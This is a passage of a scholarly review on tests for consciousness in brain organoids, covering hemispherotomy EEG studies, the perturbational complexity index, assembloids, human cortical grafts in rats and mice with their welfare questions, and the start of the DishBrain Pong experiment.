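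Even if an organoid is assumed to be conscious, the theories disagree about what it would experience. On Owen and colleagues' account of IIT, it would feel pain only if its causal structure matched the kind that goes with pain in a human brain. This criterion is precise, but nobody can check whether an organoid meets it. Solms and Panksepp would reject the assumption of consciousness, because the tissue has no brainstem. Workspace theory allows for neutral experiences but doesn't let us determine what an organoid's would be about.

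The exercise can help researchers decide which changes to an organoid deserve the most attention. Another million cortical neurons would make the honeybee comparison more impressive without giving the tissue any obvious new way to suffer. Adding a small amount of tissue that processes pain or generates emotion could matter far more, even if it hardly changed the neuron count.

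## Surgically isolated human cortex and tests for tissue that cannot report

Hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy, can show what mature human cortex does when it is cut off from the senses and the body. Cortical organoids can't show this because they have never had either. Surgeons cut the fibres that connect a diseased hemisphere, or a large part of it, to the brainstem, the thalamus, the basal ganglia and the other hemisphere, so that seizures can no longer spread. They leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply intact because removing it causes more complications. The patients, mostly children, rely on the other hemisphere, and they recover at least some movement and sensation and can say how they feel.

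The disconnected cortex can't produce movement and receives no sensory signals, except smell in some patients. The child can't report any experience it may have, because it has no connection to the parts of the brain that produce speech. In these respects it resembles an organoid, but it is a far better candidate for consciousness because it has the size and regional structure of human cortex and developed in a body with working senses. Croxford and Bayne's embodiment argument against organoids therefore doesn't exclude it.

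### Islands of awareness

Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020), in *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, ask whether a brain could support consciousness while completely cut off from the body and the world. They use "islands of awareness" to mean conscious states that sensory input doesn't shape and motor output can't express. According to *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, a letter from GIGA, a research institute in Liège, Bayne and colleagues consider three candidates: disconnected hemispheres, brains kept alive outside the skull, and cerebral organoids.

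Partial disconnection doesn't abolish experience. People who go blind stay conscious, and so do people with locked-in syndrome, who are awake but almost completely paralysed. Dreamers have vivid experiences with little input or output. In all these people, though, the cortex is still connected to the thalamus and brainstem.

There is also good evidence that one hemisphere is enough for consciousness. People remain conscious after surgeons remove the other hemisphere, or while an anaesthetic inactivates it for a few minutes. When surgeons separate the hemispheres to treat epilepsy without isolating either, each keeps its connections to the structures below. Hemispherotomy also cuts those connections on the isolated side, so none of this evidence settles whether that side has experiences of its own.

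Researchers first looked for an answer with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) reports on two children. Activity in different regions of the isolated hemisphere still rose and fell together, as it does in a resting brain. A statistical classifier matched the pattern to that of minimally conscious patients, who show faint and inconsistent signs of awareness. A later study of more patients found that all the usual resting networks had survived, including the default mode network, which is active when people daydream. The team behind that study raised the possibility of an island of awareness.

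The scans are weak evidence either way. The same networks persist in deep sleep, under general anaesthesia and even in coma, and psychedelic drugs can disrupt the default mode network in people having intense experiences. Functional MRI also measures the brain's electrical activity only indirectly, through the blood supply, according to Scientific American.

### Slow waves in an awake patient

Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, searched a Milan hospital's records and found ten children with suitable recordings of the brain's electrical activity from before and after surgery. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large region at the back and side of the brain in the other three. The children were between 2 and 11 years old at the first recording, and the second took place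 7 to 35 months after the operation. Both times, they lay awake on a bed or in a parent's arms while 19 electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG). A neurologist removed every stretch with epileptic discharges, which left an average of about seven minutes per recording.

The researchers measured the strength of waves slower than two cycles a second, which dominate the EEG in deep sleep. They also calculated the spectral exponent, which describes the balance between slow and fast activity. In an EEG, power P falls as frequency f rises, roughly according to

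P ∝ f^b

where b is the exponent. If b is −2, doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter, and if b is −3, to an eighth. A more negative exponent therefore means that slow waves dominate more. Earlier studies had found that the exponent tracks consciousness across sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury, including in people who are conscious but can't show it. Because it is a ratio of slow to fast activity, it is also less sensitive to how much cortex lies under the electrodes.

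After surgery, slow waves grew stronger and the exponent became more negative on the disconnected side in all ten children. Neither measure changed significantly in the other hemisphere. Colombo and colleagues then compared the patients with 44 healthy children whom another team had recorded awake and asleep. The connected hemisphere scored close to the waking range. The isolated cortex scored between the two deepest stages of non-REM sleep, when vivid dreams are less common, although the patients were awake. In nine of the ten patients, its value lay outside the healthy waking range.

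The connected hemisphere had also lost its links to the other side, so the slowing on the isolated side probably comes from losing input from the thalamus and brainstem. Without that input, neurons across a patch of cortex repeatedly fall silent together, which interrupts the longer chains of activity that a waking brain sustains. Colombo and colleagues regard this as the default state of cortical tissue. Researchers had seen it in slices and in surgically isolated strips of animal cortex, but never for years in a person.

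The result fits several theories. Merker and Solms would expect cortex without a brainstem to lose consciousness, and so would critics who think the brainstem only keeps the cortex active. According to workspace theories, the silences should prevent content that wins access to the workspace from sustaining itself. According to IIT, silence alone doesn't reduce consciousness, but integration should fall when neurons briefly can't respond to one another. The study is therefore evidence about isolated cortex, but it hardly helps to decide which theory is right.

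Slow waves are evidence of reduced consciousness, not proof of its absence. In one large survey, people reported no experience in about 70% of cases in the deepest stage of sleep, but reported some in the rest. In three earlier studies that woke people throughout the night, between 12% and 45% of awakenings from non-REM sleep produced a dream report. Children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, are awake and responsive even though their EEG is full of large slow waves.

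The isolated cortex's activity also differed from normal sleep. Its slow waves were smaller and longer than those of sleeping children, and it lacked spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus generates during sleep. This may strengthen the case against awareness, because in sleep studies large, steep waves tend to accompany dreams, while small, shallow ones predict that a sleeper will report nothing on waking. The waves in the isolated cortex look more like the small, shallow type, but Colombo and colleagues want recordings with many more electrodes before they rely on that comparison.

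Ten patients is a small sample, and their isolated cortex was never healthy. Even before surgery, its average exponent was close to that of light sleep. No one recorded the children overnight, so we don't know whether the isolated side has its own cycles. Electrodes on the scalp can also miss a small region whose activity differs from its neighbours'. In one patient with an isolated piece of frontal lobe, electrodes inside the skull picked up local bursts separated by silence, a pattern typical of very deep anaesthesia. This suggests less consciousness than the scalp recording did, but in some sleep disorders electrodes inside the brain have found patches of waking activity that the scalp recording missed.

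Older work found that small isolated strips of animal cortex produce bursts separated by long silences, while larger strips produce continuous slow waves. A cortical organoid's bursts may likewise be what any small piece of cortex produces without outside input.

The hemispherotomy study makes consciousness in an ordinary cortical organoid seem less likely. If a whole hemisphere with years of experience enters a state like deep sleep once it loses its inputs, a few millimetres of immature cortex that never had those inputs is even less likely to be conscious. This inference applies to cortex alone, not to tissue that includes a working source of arousal.

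### The perturbational complexity index

The spectral exponent describes spontaneous activity. The perturbational complexity index, which Massimini's group in Milan developed, measures how the cortex responds to a disturbance.

An investigator holds a magnetic coil against the head and delivers a brief pulse that makes neurons in one patch of cortex fire. EEG electrodes record how the activity spreads over the next fraction of a second. The investigator repeats the pulse many times and averages the recordings to reduce noise. Software then converts the averaged response into a grid, with a row for each place in the cortex and a column for each moment. It enters a 1 wherever activity is clearly above its usual level and a 0 everywhere else.

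The next step is to compress the grid, much as a computer shrinks a file by storing repeated patterns only once. The index is

PCI = (c × log₂L) ÷ (L × H)

where c is the number of distinct patterns the compression program needs, L is the number of entries in the grid, and H measures how evenly the entries are split between ones and zeros. H is 1 when the split is equal. Suppose a grid has 1,024 entries, half of them ones. If the program needs 30 patterns, the index is (30 × 10) ÷ 1,024, or about 0.29. With 60 patterns it is about 0.59, and a random grid would score close to 1.

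Lavazza and Massimini (2018), in *Cerebral organoids*, explain that the score can be low for two reasons. The activity may stay near the stimulated spot, which suggests that the parts of the cortex aren't communicating. Or it may spread widely but take the same form everywhere, which suggests that the parts aren't doing different things. A high score requires a response that spreads widely and varies from place to place.

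In 2016, Silvia Casarotto and colleagues published the standard threshold for judging from the score whether someone is conscious. They used 150 healthy volunteers and brain-injured patients who could say whether they had been conscious, in states that included wakefulness, dreaming, deep sleep and anaesthesia. A threshold of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious states without error. The team then tested patients who couldn't communicate. Of 38 in a minimally conscious state, 36 scored above the threshold, a sensitivity of 94.7%. So did 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state, who open their eyes but show no sign of awareness.

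Those nine patients are the most important cases for organoids. They may have been conscious but unable to show it, or the index may have been wrong about them, and a test calibrated on reports can't determine which. The index has an excellent record where its results can be checked, but its error rate elsewhere is unknown.

Colombo and colleagues did not measure the index in their patients, but they recommend doing so next because it can detect consciousness even when slow waves are strong. A high score in an isolated hemisphere would undermine the reassuring interpretation of their results.

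### Slices and cultures

In 2018 Mattia D'Andola and colleagues adapted the index to slices of animal cortex, using electrical pulses in place of the magnetic coil. Untreated slices produce slow oscillations, and their responses to the pulses were simple. Drugs that suppressed the oscillations made the responses more complex, and making the neurons more excitable did so to a lesser degree.

The sleep-like state of isolated cortex is therefore partly reversible. The brainstem keeps the cortex awake largely by releasing chemicals into it, and a technician can add similar chemicals to the liquid around a slice. A laboratory could do the same for an organoid. Nobody gave the children's isolated cortex a substitute for its missing arousal signals, so the hemispherotomy results offer limited reassurance about an organoid that receives one.

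Ilaria Colombi and colleagues tried something similar in 2021 with loose cortical neurons that had grown into a network on an electrode array. They added carbachol, a drug that imitates one of the brain's arousal chemicals. Spontaneous activity became much more complex, but responses to stimulation became only moderately more complex. Colombi and colleagues suggest that a network needs suitable circuits, with feedback loops and strong sideways connections, as well as the right chemistry. A cortical organoid has more structure than a loose culture and less than a slice of mature cortex, so one might expect it to fall between them.

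Hardly anyone would say that adding a drug to the dish makes a slice conscious. The experiments show that the index measures how richly the parts of a small network affect one another, but not that it indicates the same thing in a dish as in a person.

### Lavazza and Massimini's proposal for organoids

Lavazza, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, and Massimini worried that an organoid might one day feel pain without anybody noticing. They compare such an organoid to an unresponsive patient. In both cases the investigator needs a measure that doesn't depend on senses, movement or communication, and the index was designed to work without them. They suggest a finer version that uses light to stimulate chosen neurons and a dye or protein that glows when cells are active. Above some score, a laboratory would have to stop treating the organoid as ordinary biological material and have a serious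 ethical discussion before manipulating or destroying it.

Lavazza and Massimini call this a very rudimentary starting point. No test of consciousness for organoids existed in 2018, and they thought sentience in a dish was still remote. None of the organoids they knew of had shown the complex electrical activity of a working cortex.

The figure of 0.31 can't be applied directly to organoids because it is specific to a particular arrangement of coil, electrodes and software. A magnetic pulse excites a patch of cortex larger than a whole organoid, and a chip that records from hundreds of points within a few millimetres produces a different kind of grid from electrodes spread over a head. Changing the number of recording sites, the length of the recording or the rule for what counts as a response could shift the score even if the tissue stayed the same.

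A laboratory could choose a new threshold for its own equipment, but it would have nothing to calibrate it against. Researchers can compare the same person's brain awake and asleep, but they have no organoid that they know to be conscious and no agreed way to make one conscious. Lavazza and Massimini propose moving gradually from adults in different states to newborns, other primates, rodents and finally organoids. Newborns and rodents can't describe their experiences, but their behaviour provides some independent evidence. The step to organoids removes that evidence and also moves from whole brains to fragments. Lavazza and Massimini expect at most a coarse comparison on a common scale.

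Even a perfectly calibrated version would leave open whether an organoid could suffer, which was the worry that prompted the proposal.

### How far the index depends on IIT

The index grew out of IIT's claim that consciousness requires a system to be both unified and internally varied. A doctor can use the index without believing this, because its use in hospitals is justified by its agreement with what people report. Even if IIT were false, the index would still have sorted the 150 people in the benchmark correctly.

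An organoid gives no reports, so trust in the index needs another justification, and the obvious one is IIT. But IIT supports the index only weakly, because the score has no mathematical link to Φ in realistic tissue. A low score also wouldn't rule out consciousness in an organoid under IIT, since even a two-part light detector is minimally conscious according to the theory.

People who reject IIT could still find the score informative. A workspace theorist might take a complex response as a sign that parts of the tissue can influence one another, which broadcast requires, but would still want to know what was being broadcast. The score is less useful to Merker and Solms, because researchers calibrated it on the cortex, and a piece of brainstem that generated crude feelings might respond quite simply to a pulse.

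For now the index would be most useful for comparing the same organoid's scores over time. If the score rose sharply after a laboratory added a drug or a new type of tissue, that would be a reason to look more closely, without anyone having to defend a threshold.

### Melloni and Dehaene's framework

*Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (2024) concludes that most proposed tests of consciousness are of limited use and that many of the groups that most need a test have none. The neuroscientist Lucia Melloni and the workspace theorist Stanislas Dehaene proposed an experimental framework for organoids on 11 November 2026, in a special issue of *Neuron* on brain organoids. Melloni is quoted in a notice from her university in Bochum, *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen* (Weiler, 2026), as saying that she doesn't believe present organoids are conscious. She thinks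 later ones could conceivably be, because the technology is moving so fast, and she wants scientists to work out how to test them before that happens.

Researchers who design a test after seeing a surprising recording can easily choose the criterion that gives the answer they prefer. Agreeing beforehand on what would count as a positive result makes this harder, and it also makes a negative result more informative.

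Workspace theory suggests an experiment independent of Melloni and Dehaene's proposal. A laboratory could stimulate one part of an organoid with gradually stronger pulses and look for ignition, a sudden jump in activity. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) looks for comparable dynamics in artificial agents by interfering with a stimulus, much as psychologists mask a picture by flashing another one straight after it. A second pulse could interfere with the first in the organoid in the same way.

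Organoids already produce all-or-nothing bursts, so a sudden jump in activity wouldn't be enough. The researcher would need to apply at least two distinguishable stimuli and show that activity far from the stimulated site depended on which one was applied. The researcher would also have to show that other groups of cells responded differently as a result, since otherwise only the researcher would be using the information. This last requirement is the hardest to meet in tissue with no known division of labour, and it is close to what Croxford and Bayne demand before calling activity a representation.

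An organoid that passed would be the first to meet a substantial part of workspace theory's conditions. Anyone who thinks those conditions are sufficient would have to take it seriously as a candidate for consciousness. Solms would still object that it lacked a brainstem, and a supporter of IIT would object that the experiment had measured the tissue's activity rather than its physical structure, which is what matters under IIT.

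## Organoids joined together or transplanted into animals

A single cortical organoid lacks a thalamus, a brainstem, sense organs and muscles. Laboratories can now supply each of these in some form by joining organoids that resemble different parts of the nervous system or by transplanting human tissue into an animal. They do this mainly to get better models of disease. As Kelley, Revah and colleagues explain in *Host circuit engagement of human cortical organoids transplanted in rodents*, organoids in a dish lack sensory inputs and surroundings that researchers think they need to mature. Several of these additions are also required by at least one theory of consciousness.

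### Assembloids

To make an assembloid, researchers grow each organoid separately, with its own sequence of chemicals, and then leave two or more of them touching. The surfaces fuse within days. Over the following weeks, neurons in one organoid grow axons, the long fibres that carry signals to other cells, into the next. The researchers rely on the fact that young neurons tend to connect with the kinds of cells they would connect with in an embryo. They test the connections by making neurons in one part fire and checking for a response in another.

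In 2020 Jimena Andersen and colleagues, in Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford, joined three tissues in a row to make an assembloid: a cortical organoid, an organoid resembling the hindbrain and upper spinal cord, and a ball of human muscle cells. Cortical neurons connected to the spinal tissue, and motor neurons there connected to the muscle. When the team stimulated the cortical organoid, the muscle contracted. Movement commands take the same route in a person, but the assembloid had no reason to move and no sense organ to detect the movement.

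In 2025, Pașca's group built a pathway that runs in the opposite direction. They joined four organoids in a row. The first contained sensory neurons like those that serve the skin, and the others modelled the spinal cord, thalamus and cortex. In a person, this pathway carries signals about injury from the body to the brain. When the team applied a chemical that activates pain-sensing neurons, they saw a coordinated response across the assembloid. They then altered the gene for an ion channel that people born insensitive to pain lack. Without the channel, the four parts no longer fired in step. A variant of the gene linked to extreme pain made them fire together too much.

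Detecting damage is different from feeling pain, though it is understandable that this assembloid would worry people. Sensory neurons in an anaesthetised patient still respond to the surgeon's knife. The mutations change how well the signal travels, which confirms that the assembloid reproduces the signal's transmission but doesn't settle whether anything unpleasant happens when it arrives. In a whole brain, the unpleasantness also depends on regions the researchers left out, including the amygdala and parts of the brainstem. Still, the experiment joined pain-processing tissue to a cortical organoid, and additions of this kind call for the most attention.

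Also in 2025, Anannya Kshirsagar and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University joined a cerebral organoid to one resembling the midbrain and hindbrain, and to a third made of blood-vessel cells. The result contained about 80% of the groups of cells found in a human embryo's brain at roughly four to six weeks. Their evidence is mostly about which cell types were present and which chemical signals passed between vessel cells and neurons. They did not show that the hindbrain tissue made the cerebral tissue more or less active, which would matter under Merker's and Solms's theories. Much of the hindbrain, including the cerebellum, has little to do with arousal, so the word "hindbrain" in a description of an organoid shouldn't by itself cause concern.

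### Human tissue in the brains of rats

A transplanted organoid gains a blood supply, a thalamus, a brainstem and a body in one operation. In *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids* (2022), Revah, Gore and colleagues put human cortical organoids into the touch area of newborn rats' cortex. At that age, fibres from the thalamus are still growing towards their targets, and some grew into the human tissue. When the researchers later moved the rats' whiskers, human neurons responded.

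The team also tested whether signals could travel from the graft to the rest of the rat. They gave the human neurons a protein that makes them fire in blue light and ran an optical fibre to the graft. A thirsty rat could get water by licking a spout while the blue light was on. Licking during a red light, which did not activate the neurons, produced no water. Over 15 days, the rats learned to lick more during the blue light. Rats whose human cells lacked the light-sensitive protein did not learn this, so the rats that did learn can't simply have been responding to the colour they saw.

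The rat's own brain used the activity of human neurons as a cue for licking. This comes closer to meeting Croxford and Bayne's condition about representation than anything researchers have shown in a dish. The licking doesn't show that the rat felt anything when the blue light came on, because people can learn to respond to signals they never notice.

Visual signals as well as touch can reach a graft. The Scientist's *Human Brain Organoids Transplanted Into Rats Respond to Visual Stimuli* describes a human organoid that responded to flashing lights after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania placed it in a damaged rat brain.

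### Mice with a mostly human cortex

The grafts in rats were added to a nearly complete brain. In a study published in *Nature* on 16 September 2026, Konstantin Kaganovsky, Pașca and colleagues instead gave mice a cortex made mostly of human cells. Stanford Report's *Researchers create advanced model for studying brain development, disorders* (2026) presents the mice as a way to study conditions such as epilepsy, schizophrenia and cerebral palsy inside a complete nervous system.

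The team's main obstacle was competition from the host's neurons, which connect with one another before the slower-maturing human neurons start to form connections. In mouse embryos, the researchers therefore deleted a gene that controls the formation of the cortex and the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Cottier reports in *Transplanted human ‘mini brains’ mesh with mouse minds* that the animals were born with about half the normal brain volume. They are called apallial mice, after the pallium, the part of the brain that includes the cortex and hippocampus. The mice also had weakened immune systems, which made them less likely to reject human cells.

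A few days after the mice were born, the researchers placed four cortical organoids in the gap, each with about 100,000 neurons. Three months later the human tissue had grown to 4.7 times its original volume, and it eventually held roughly four million neurons. The team calls mice with these grafts "xenocortical". Farahany and Seth (2026) report in *Xenocortical mice* that the human tissue made up 91.9% of the cortical tissue in the seven animals measured. The thalamus, brainstem and cerebellum were still the mouse's own.

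Fibres from the grafts reached the thalamus and even the spinal cord, and mouse neurons grew connections into the human tissue. Outside experts disagree about how much this shows. In Knoblich, Helmstaedter and Schäfer (2026), *Mäuse mit Großhirn aus menschlichen Stammzellen*, the stem-cell biologist Jürgen Knoblich thinks the human cells clearly integrated fully into the mouse's nervous system. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice*, Simon Schäfer, who works on organoids in Munich, thinks the study documents the anatomy well but doesn't show that the connections do anything useful.

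Schäfer's caution seems right, because the grafts were still immature. They produced local bursts of activity and waves that crossed the whole graft in about a tenth of a second, both of which resemble activity in the human fetal cortex midway through pregnancy. Farahany and Seth compare the graft to an orchestra tuning up.

### What the mice could do

The researchers compared xenocortical mice with apallial mice that had no graft and with control mice that had an ordinary cortex. The apallial group is essential because a mouse can do a lot without a cortex. It breathes, sleeps and wakes, walks about and reproduces, although it struggles with complex learning, memory and fine coordination. We therefore learn very little about a xenocortical mouse's human neurons from seeing it explore its cage. *When sentience becomes a moving target* (Farahany, Seth and Lavazza, 2026) reports more informative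 results, which are given below.

| Test | Control mice | Apallial mice | Xenocortical mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering explored parts of a Y-shaped maze | Above chance | Not above chance | Above chance |
| Learning to link a signal to an event after a gap | Normal | Impaired | Impaired |
| Time spent at the centre of a dark chamber | More | More | Less |
| Withdrawing from heat and touch | Similar | Similar | Similar |
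| Gait after a period without enough oxygen | No such deficit | No such deficit | Impaired |

The maze result is the best evidence that the graft restored an ability. Xenocortical mice also walked with fine coordination more often than apallial mice, and in an analysis of spontaneous behaviour they fell between the other two groups. But Kaganovsky and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the human neurons were necessary or sufficient for any of this. A graft might help without processing any information about the maze. For example, neurons in the thalamus tend to die when they have no cortex to connect to, so human tissue could improve behaviour just by keeping the mouse's own thalamus healthier. Researchers could test this by silencing the graft while the mouse is in the maze and seeing whether its performance falls to chance.

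In the oxygen experiment, which imitates one cause of cerebral palsy, lack of oxygen damaged the graft and disturbed the animals' gait. The same treatment did not disturb the gait of mice without a graft, so human tissue can affect how a mouse walks, at least when the tissue is injured. However, an injured graft might disrupt the healthy brain around it even if it had contributed nothing before the injury.

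Trace conditioning, which is learning to link two events separated by a gap, bears more directly on consciousness. An animal might hear a sound and, after a pause, feel a puff of air, so it has to remember the sound during the pause. Some researchers treat success as a sign of consciousness in animals. The xenocortical mice did poorly, but Farahany and Seth point out that the apallial mice had the same deficit. The deficit may therefore come from the missing mouse cortex, in which case we can learn little from it about the human tissue that replaced that cortex.

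Knoblich doubts that the mice will be much use for studying human thought, because the graft restored only a small part of what the animals had lost. Cottier quotes a more enthusiastic neuroscientist, Simon Hippenmeyer, who calls the method "absolutely transformative" for research on development and disease. Both views can be right, since researchers could still use the tissue to study how lack of oxygen injures human neurons even if it never helps a mouse think.

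### Welfare and the team's safeguards

The dark-chamber result worries Farahany and Seth most. Researchers usually treat avoiding the centre of an open space as a possible sign of anxiety, and the xenocortical mice avoided it more than either other group. They also reared up on their hind legs less often than control mice, though no less often than apallial mice. Since apallial mice also lack a cortex, the missing cortex alone doesn't seem to explain why the xenocortical mice avoided the centre, and the graft or the operation may have contributed. But a mouse can keep to the edges for reasons other than anxiety, such as poor coordination or altered senses. Neither Farahany and Seth nor Lavazza treats the behaviour as proof of distress.

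Lavazza, who had earlier proposed a complexity test for organoids with Massimini, thinks the usual signs of suffering may become unreliable in such an animal. The experiment removes tissue that may help a mouse both to suffer and to show it. Human tissue then grows in its place and changes for months. The mouse might suffer more than an ordinary one, or suffer just as much but lose familiar ways of expressing it. It might also develop forms of experience that nobody knows how to interpret. Lavazza fears that researchers would underestimate the harm.

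The similar reactions to heat and touch are only weak reassurance. An animal can pull a paw away by reflex, through circuits in the spinal cord, so a normal withdrawal shows that this protective response works but is almost no evidence of how bad the heat feels. For the same reason, the result doesn't support the idea that apallial mice cannot suffer. Lavazza notes that deeper parts of the brain, as well as the cortex, may contribute to conscious pain.

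Kaganovsky and colleagues took substantial precautions. They gave the mice extra food, weaned them late and used anaesthesia and pain relief. The cell donors had specifically agreed to the transplantation of organoids into animals. Stanford's stem-cell and animal-care committees approved the work, and the team voluntarily consulted an unpaid outside board that included patient representatives. Either Farahany or Seth served on that board, so their commentary draws on inside knowledge but is less detached than Lavazza's.

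These safeguards mainly reduce ordinary harms such as hunger and surgical pain. Farahany and Seth point out that neither Stanford committee is responsible for judging whether an animal's capacity for experience has changed. They want researchers to measure welfare at preset intervals, with a committee that can pause or end the study. They would also require an independent review before researchers let the grafts mature further, transplant assembloids, use embryos as hosts or move to another species.

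Lavazza supports regular monitoring and also points out that the breeding programme involved killing most of the littermates with an intact cortex, so that they would not compete for resources with the fragile pups born without one. A fair assessment of the experiment's harms would include those deaths, as well as the harm of creating a mouse without a cortex. We have good reason to think that the mice can suffer, but not that the human cells can.

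### What a graft adds to the host's experience

Revah and colleagues' rats are the easiest case so far to agree on. A rat has an intact cortex with many specialised regions, which gives workspace theorists a plausible candidate. It also has the densely looped connections that matter to IIT, a living body and a working brainstem. A rat with no human cells would have all of these features too, so the agreement is about rats in general and doesn't show that the graft is conscious or that it makes the rat more conscious.

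The xenocortical mice are harder to judge because the researchers removed the tissue that most theories focus on. If consciousness in mammals needs mature cortical activity, Farahany and Seth think being such a mouse may be like "nothing at all". If the brainstem and nearby structures are enough for basic experience, as Merker and Solms argue, the mouse could well be conscious, and so could an apallial mouse with no graft. On that view, Merker's observations of children born with very little cortex are a better guide to whether these animals are conscious than the activity of the human neurons.

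Under workspace theory, a graft adds something to the animal's experience only if its activity competes for access and reaches other processes. The graft in the rat could plausibly do this on a small scale. Its neurons respond to whisker touch, and the rest of the brain can learn to use their activity, but nobody has shown that touch signals from the human cells are broadcast. In the xenocortical mouse, the graft makes up most of the cortex, so it would have to serve as most of the workspace. An investigator would need to find activity in it that carries different contents at different times and that the mouse uses. A wave that sweeps across the whole graft isn't enough, for the same reason that synchronised bursts in a dish aren't.

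In IIT, φ sets the boundary of a conscious system, so the result depends on how strongly the graft and the mouse's brain affect each other compared with how strongly the parts of each affect one another. If the connections between them are rich enough, the human neurons could become part of the system that has the mouse's experiences, but if they are sparse, the graft could be a second conscious subject in the same skull. The mouse's behaviour could then reveal nothing about the graft's experience. No one can calculate which of these would happen, and the behavioural tests were not designed to distinguish them.

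Seth's biological view treats life as a requirement for consciousness. The cells were already alive in the dish, so transplantation doesn't change whether they meet it. Transplantation does connect them to a body whose temperature, oxygen and energy a nervous system has to regulate. Farahany and Seth write that a condition some people thought consciousness might require, embodied behaviour, "has now been met". Strictly, the chimeric animal meets this condition rather than the graft, because the mouse's own brain could be controlling most of the behaviour. On Merker's and Solms's views, the graft is unlikely to be what makes the mouse conscious, because the mouse already has a brainstem. The graft might still affect what the animal's feelings are about or how intense they become, which could matter a great deal for its welfare.

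Public attention has mostly focused on whether the mice could acquire something distinctively human. The grafts contained cells resembling von Economo neurons, large spindle-shaped cells found in humans, great apes, elephants, whales and some other animals, but not in rodents. Researchers associate these cells with emotion and social understanding. Human neurons also have more complex branches than rodent neurons, and each may be able to perform more complicated operations. Farahany and Seth therefore ask whether a more mature graft could give a mouse emotions with some human-like properties.

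The possibility is worth testing, but the evidence so far is weak. A cell's shape and gene activity don't determine what it does in a circuit, and a few von Economo neurons would be working with a mouse's brainstem and body. The graft also grew without the years of social life that shape human emotion. Moritz Helmstaedter, who maps neural connections in Frankfurt, says in a statement published by the Science Media Centre that nobody can yet tell whether the hybrid tissue reproduces properties of a human brain or only looks similar by superficial criteria. Farahany and Seth agree that nothing observed so far suggests a new, non-rodent ability.

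They propose tests for later animals. One checks whether the brain reacts when a sequence of sounds breaks an overall pattern, even though each local part is regular. Another uses open-ended associative learning, in which an animal can keep building on combinations it has already learned. If xenocortical mice performed more like ordinary mice as their grafts matured, this would strengthen the case for at least mouse-like consciousness. To look for something more human, researchers could test whether the mice are unusually sensitive to right angles and symmetry, as people are. But the grafts may never develop the well-organised visual cortex that this sensitivity requires, and other primates may share the sensitivity.

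The team ended the experiments 177 days after the organoids had begun to form, when the cells' gene activity roughly matched the end of the second trimester of pregnancy. Farahany and Seth cite an article that places the earliest plausible start of consciousness in human development at about this stage, because the cortex is then becoming ready for input from the thalamus. The match alone is limited cause for concern, because a fetus's cortex and thalamus develop on one schedule, while the grafts connected to a thalamus that had matured at mouse speed. The grafts also still lacked cells needed for large-scale communication with the thalamus. Still, because of the match, keeping similar animals alive for another few months would not be a minor extension of the same study.

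### What an assembloid in a dish still needs

An animal host supplies so many of the parts an organoid lacks that we can't learn from transplants when human tissue alone would become a concern. To work that out, we have to consider the missing parts one at a time.

Under workspace theory and IIT, the thalamus is the most useful part to include. It can pass signals between distant pieces of cortex, and in a brain the cortex sends fibres back to it, creating the loops that integration requires. Pașca's four-part assembloid already includes thalamic tissue, but its pathway carries one kind of signal to one piece of cortex, so that signal has nothing to compete with. A more serious candidate would have at least two cortical organoids with different inputs, such as touch and light, and another part that could use whichever signal won. Researchers could then deliver both stimuli at once and see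 whether the response to one spread throughout the tissue while the response to the other faded.

Even that assembloid might remain in something like deep sleep, as the isolated cortex of the hemispherotomy patients did. Tissue resembling the upper brainstem could supply the missing arousal, but having the right cell types wouldn't be enough. The tissue's activity would have to change the state of the cortex, preferably in cycles, and those changes should stop if a researcher cut the connection. Birch would treat an organoid with such a working brainstem as a sentience candidate.

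Whether a dish also needs a body is less clear, though Croxford and Bayne's reading of Merker and the stricter version of Seth's view both suggest it needs at least a substitute. Joining Andersen's muscle assembloid to the sensory one might let the tissue cause a contraction and then detect it. That would create a loop, but the contraction would not affect the tissue's survival. A closer substitute for a body would be a device that let the tissue control its own oxygen or sugar supply and sent back signals when either ran low. People who think consciousness begins in bodily need would have much more reason to take that arrangement seriously than a larger cortex.

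All three families would probably flag an assembloid with several cortical regions, a thalamus, a working upper brainstem and something to regulate, meaning that nobody could rule out that it met their conditions. IIT's agreement would add little, because its supporters already can't rule out a plain organoid. The brainstem is the addition most likely to change the verdict, because Merker and Solms think consciousness depends mainly on it and many other theorists accept that the cortex can't stay awake without it. It is also the part for which a laboratory could most easily supply the right cells and wrongly assume that they were working as a brainstem does.

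Alysson Muotri, a geneticist at the University of California, San Diego, argues in Cottier's article that signals from human and rodent neurons are too hard to separate in a chimera. He would rather improve fully human organoids until researchers can teach their circuits to learn and remember. Learning in these organoids might then replace some of the behaviour that scientists now observe in mice.

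## Cultured neurons trained to play games

Neurons don't have to be in an organoid or an animal to change how they fire in response to feedback. In 2022, researchers at the Melbourne company Cortical Labs and several universities reported that flat layers of cortical neurons, in a system they called DishBrain, got better at a simplified version of Pong, the video game in which a paddle has to meet a moving ball. The cultures had less structure than a cortical organoid, but they could affect the signals they received.

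The paper's title said the neurons showed both learning and sentience. The evidence for learning is fairly good, but the claim about sentience depends on an unusual definition of the word.

### How DishBrain worked

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments with mouse and human cells on chips. Most chips held either about 800,000 cells from the cortex of mouse embryos or about a million human cells. The human neurons came from stem cells that other laboratories had made from the foreskins of newborn boys. The mouse cultures were active enough to test after about ten days, while most of the human ones took about eleven weeks.

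Each chip had some 26,000 electrodes in an area of eight square millimetres. The software could record from 1,024 of them at once, but it used only eight to send signals about the game. Play then went round in a loop:

1. The software pulsed one of the eight electrodes to signal where the ball was relative to the paddle. The pulses came 4 times a second when the ball was at the far wall and up to 40 times a second as it neared the paddle.
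2. Every 10 milliseconds, the software counted the spikes in two groups of recording electrodes, which the team had labelled "motor regions" in advance. More activity in one group moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down.
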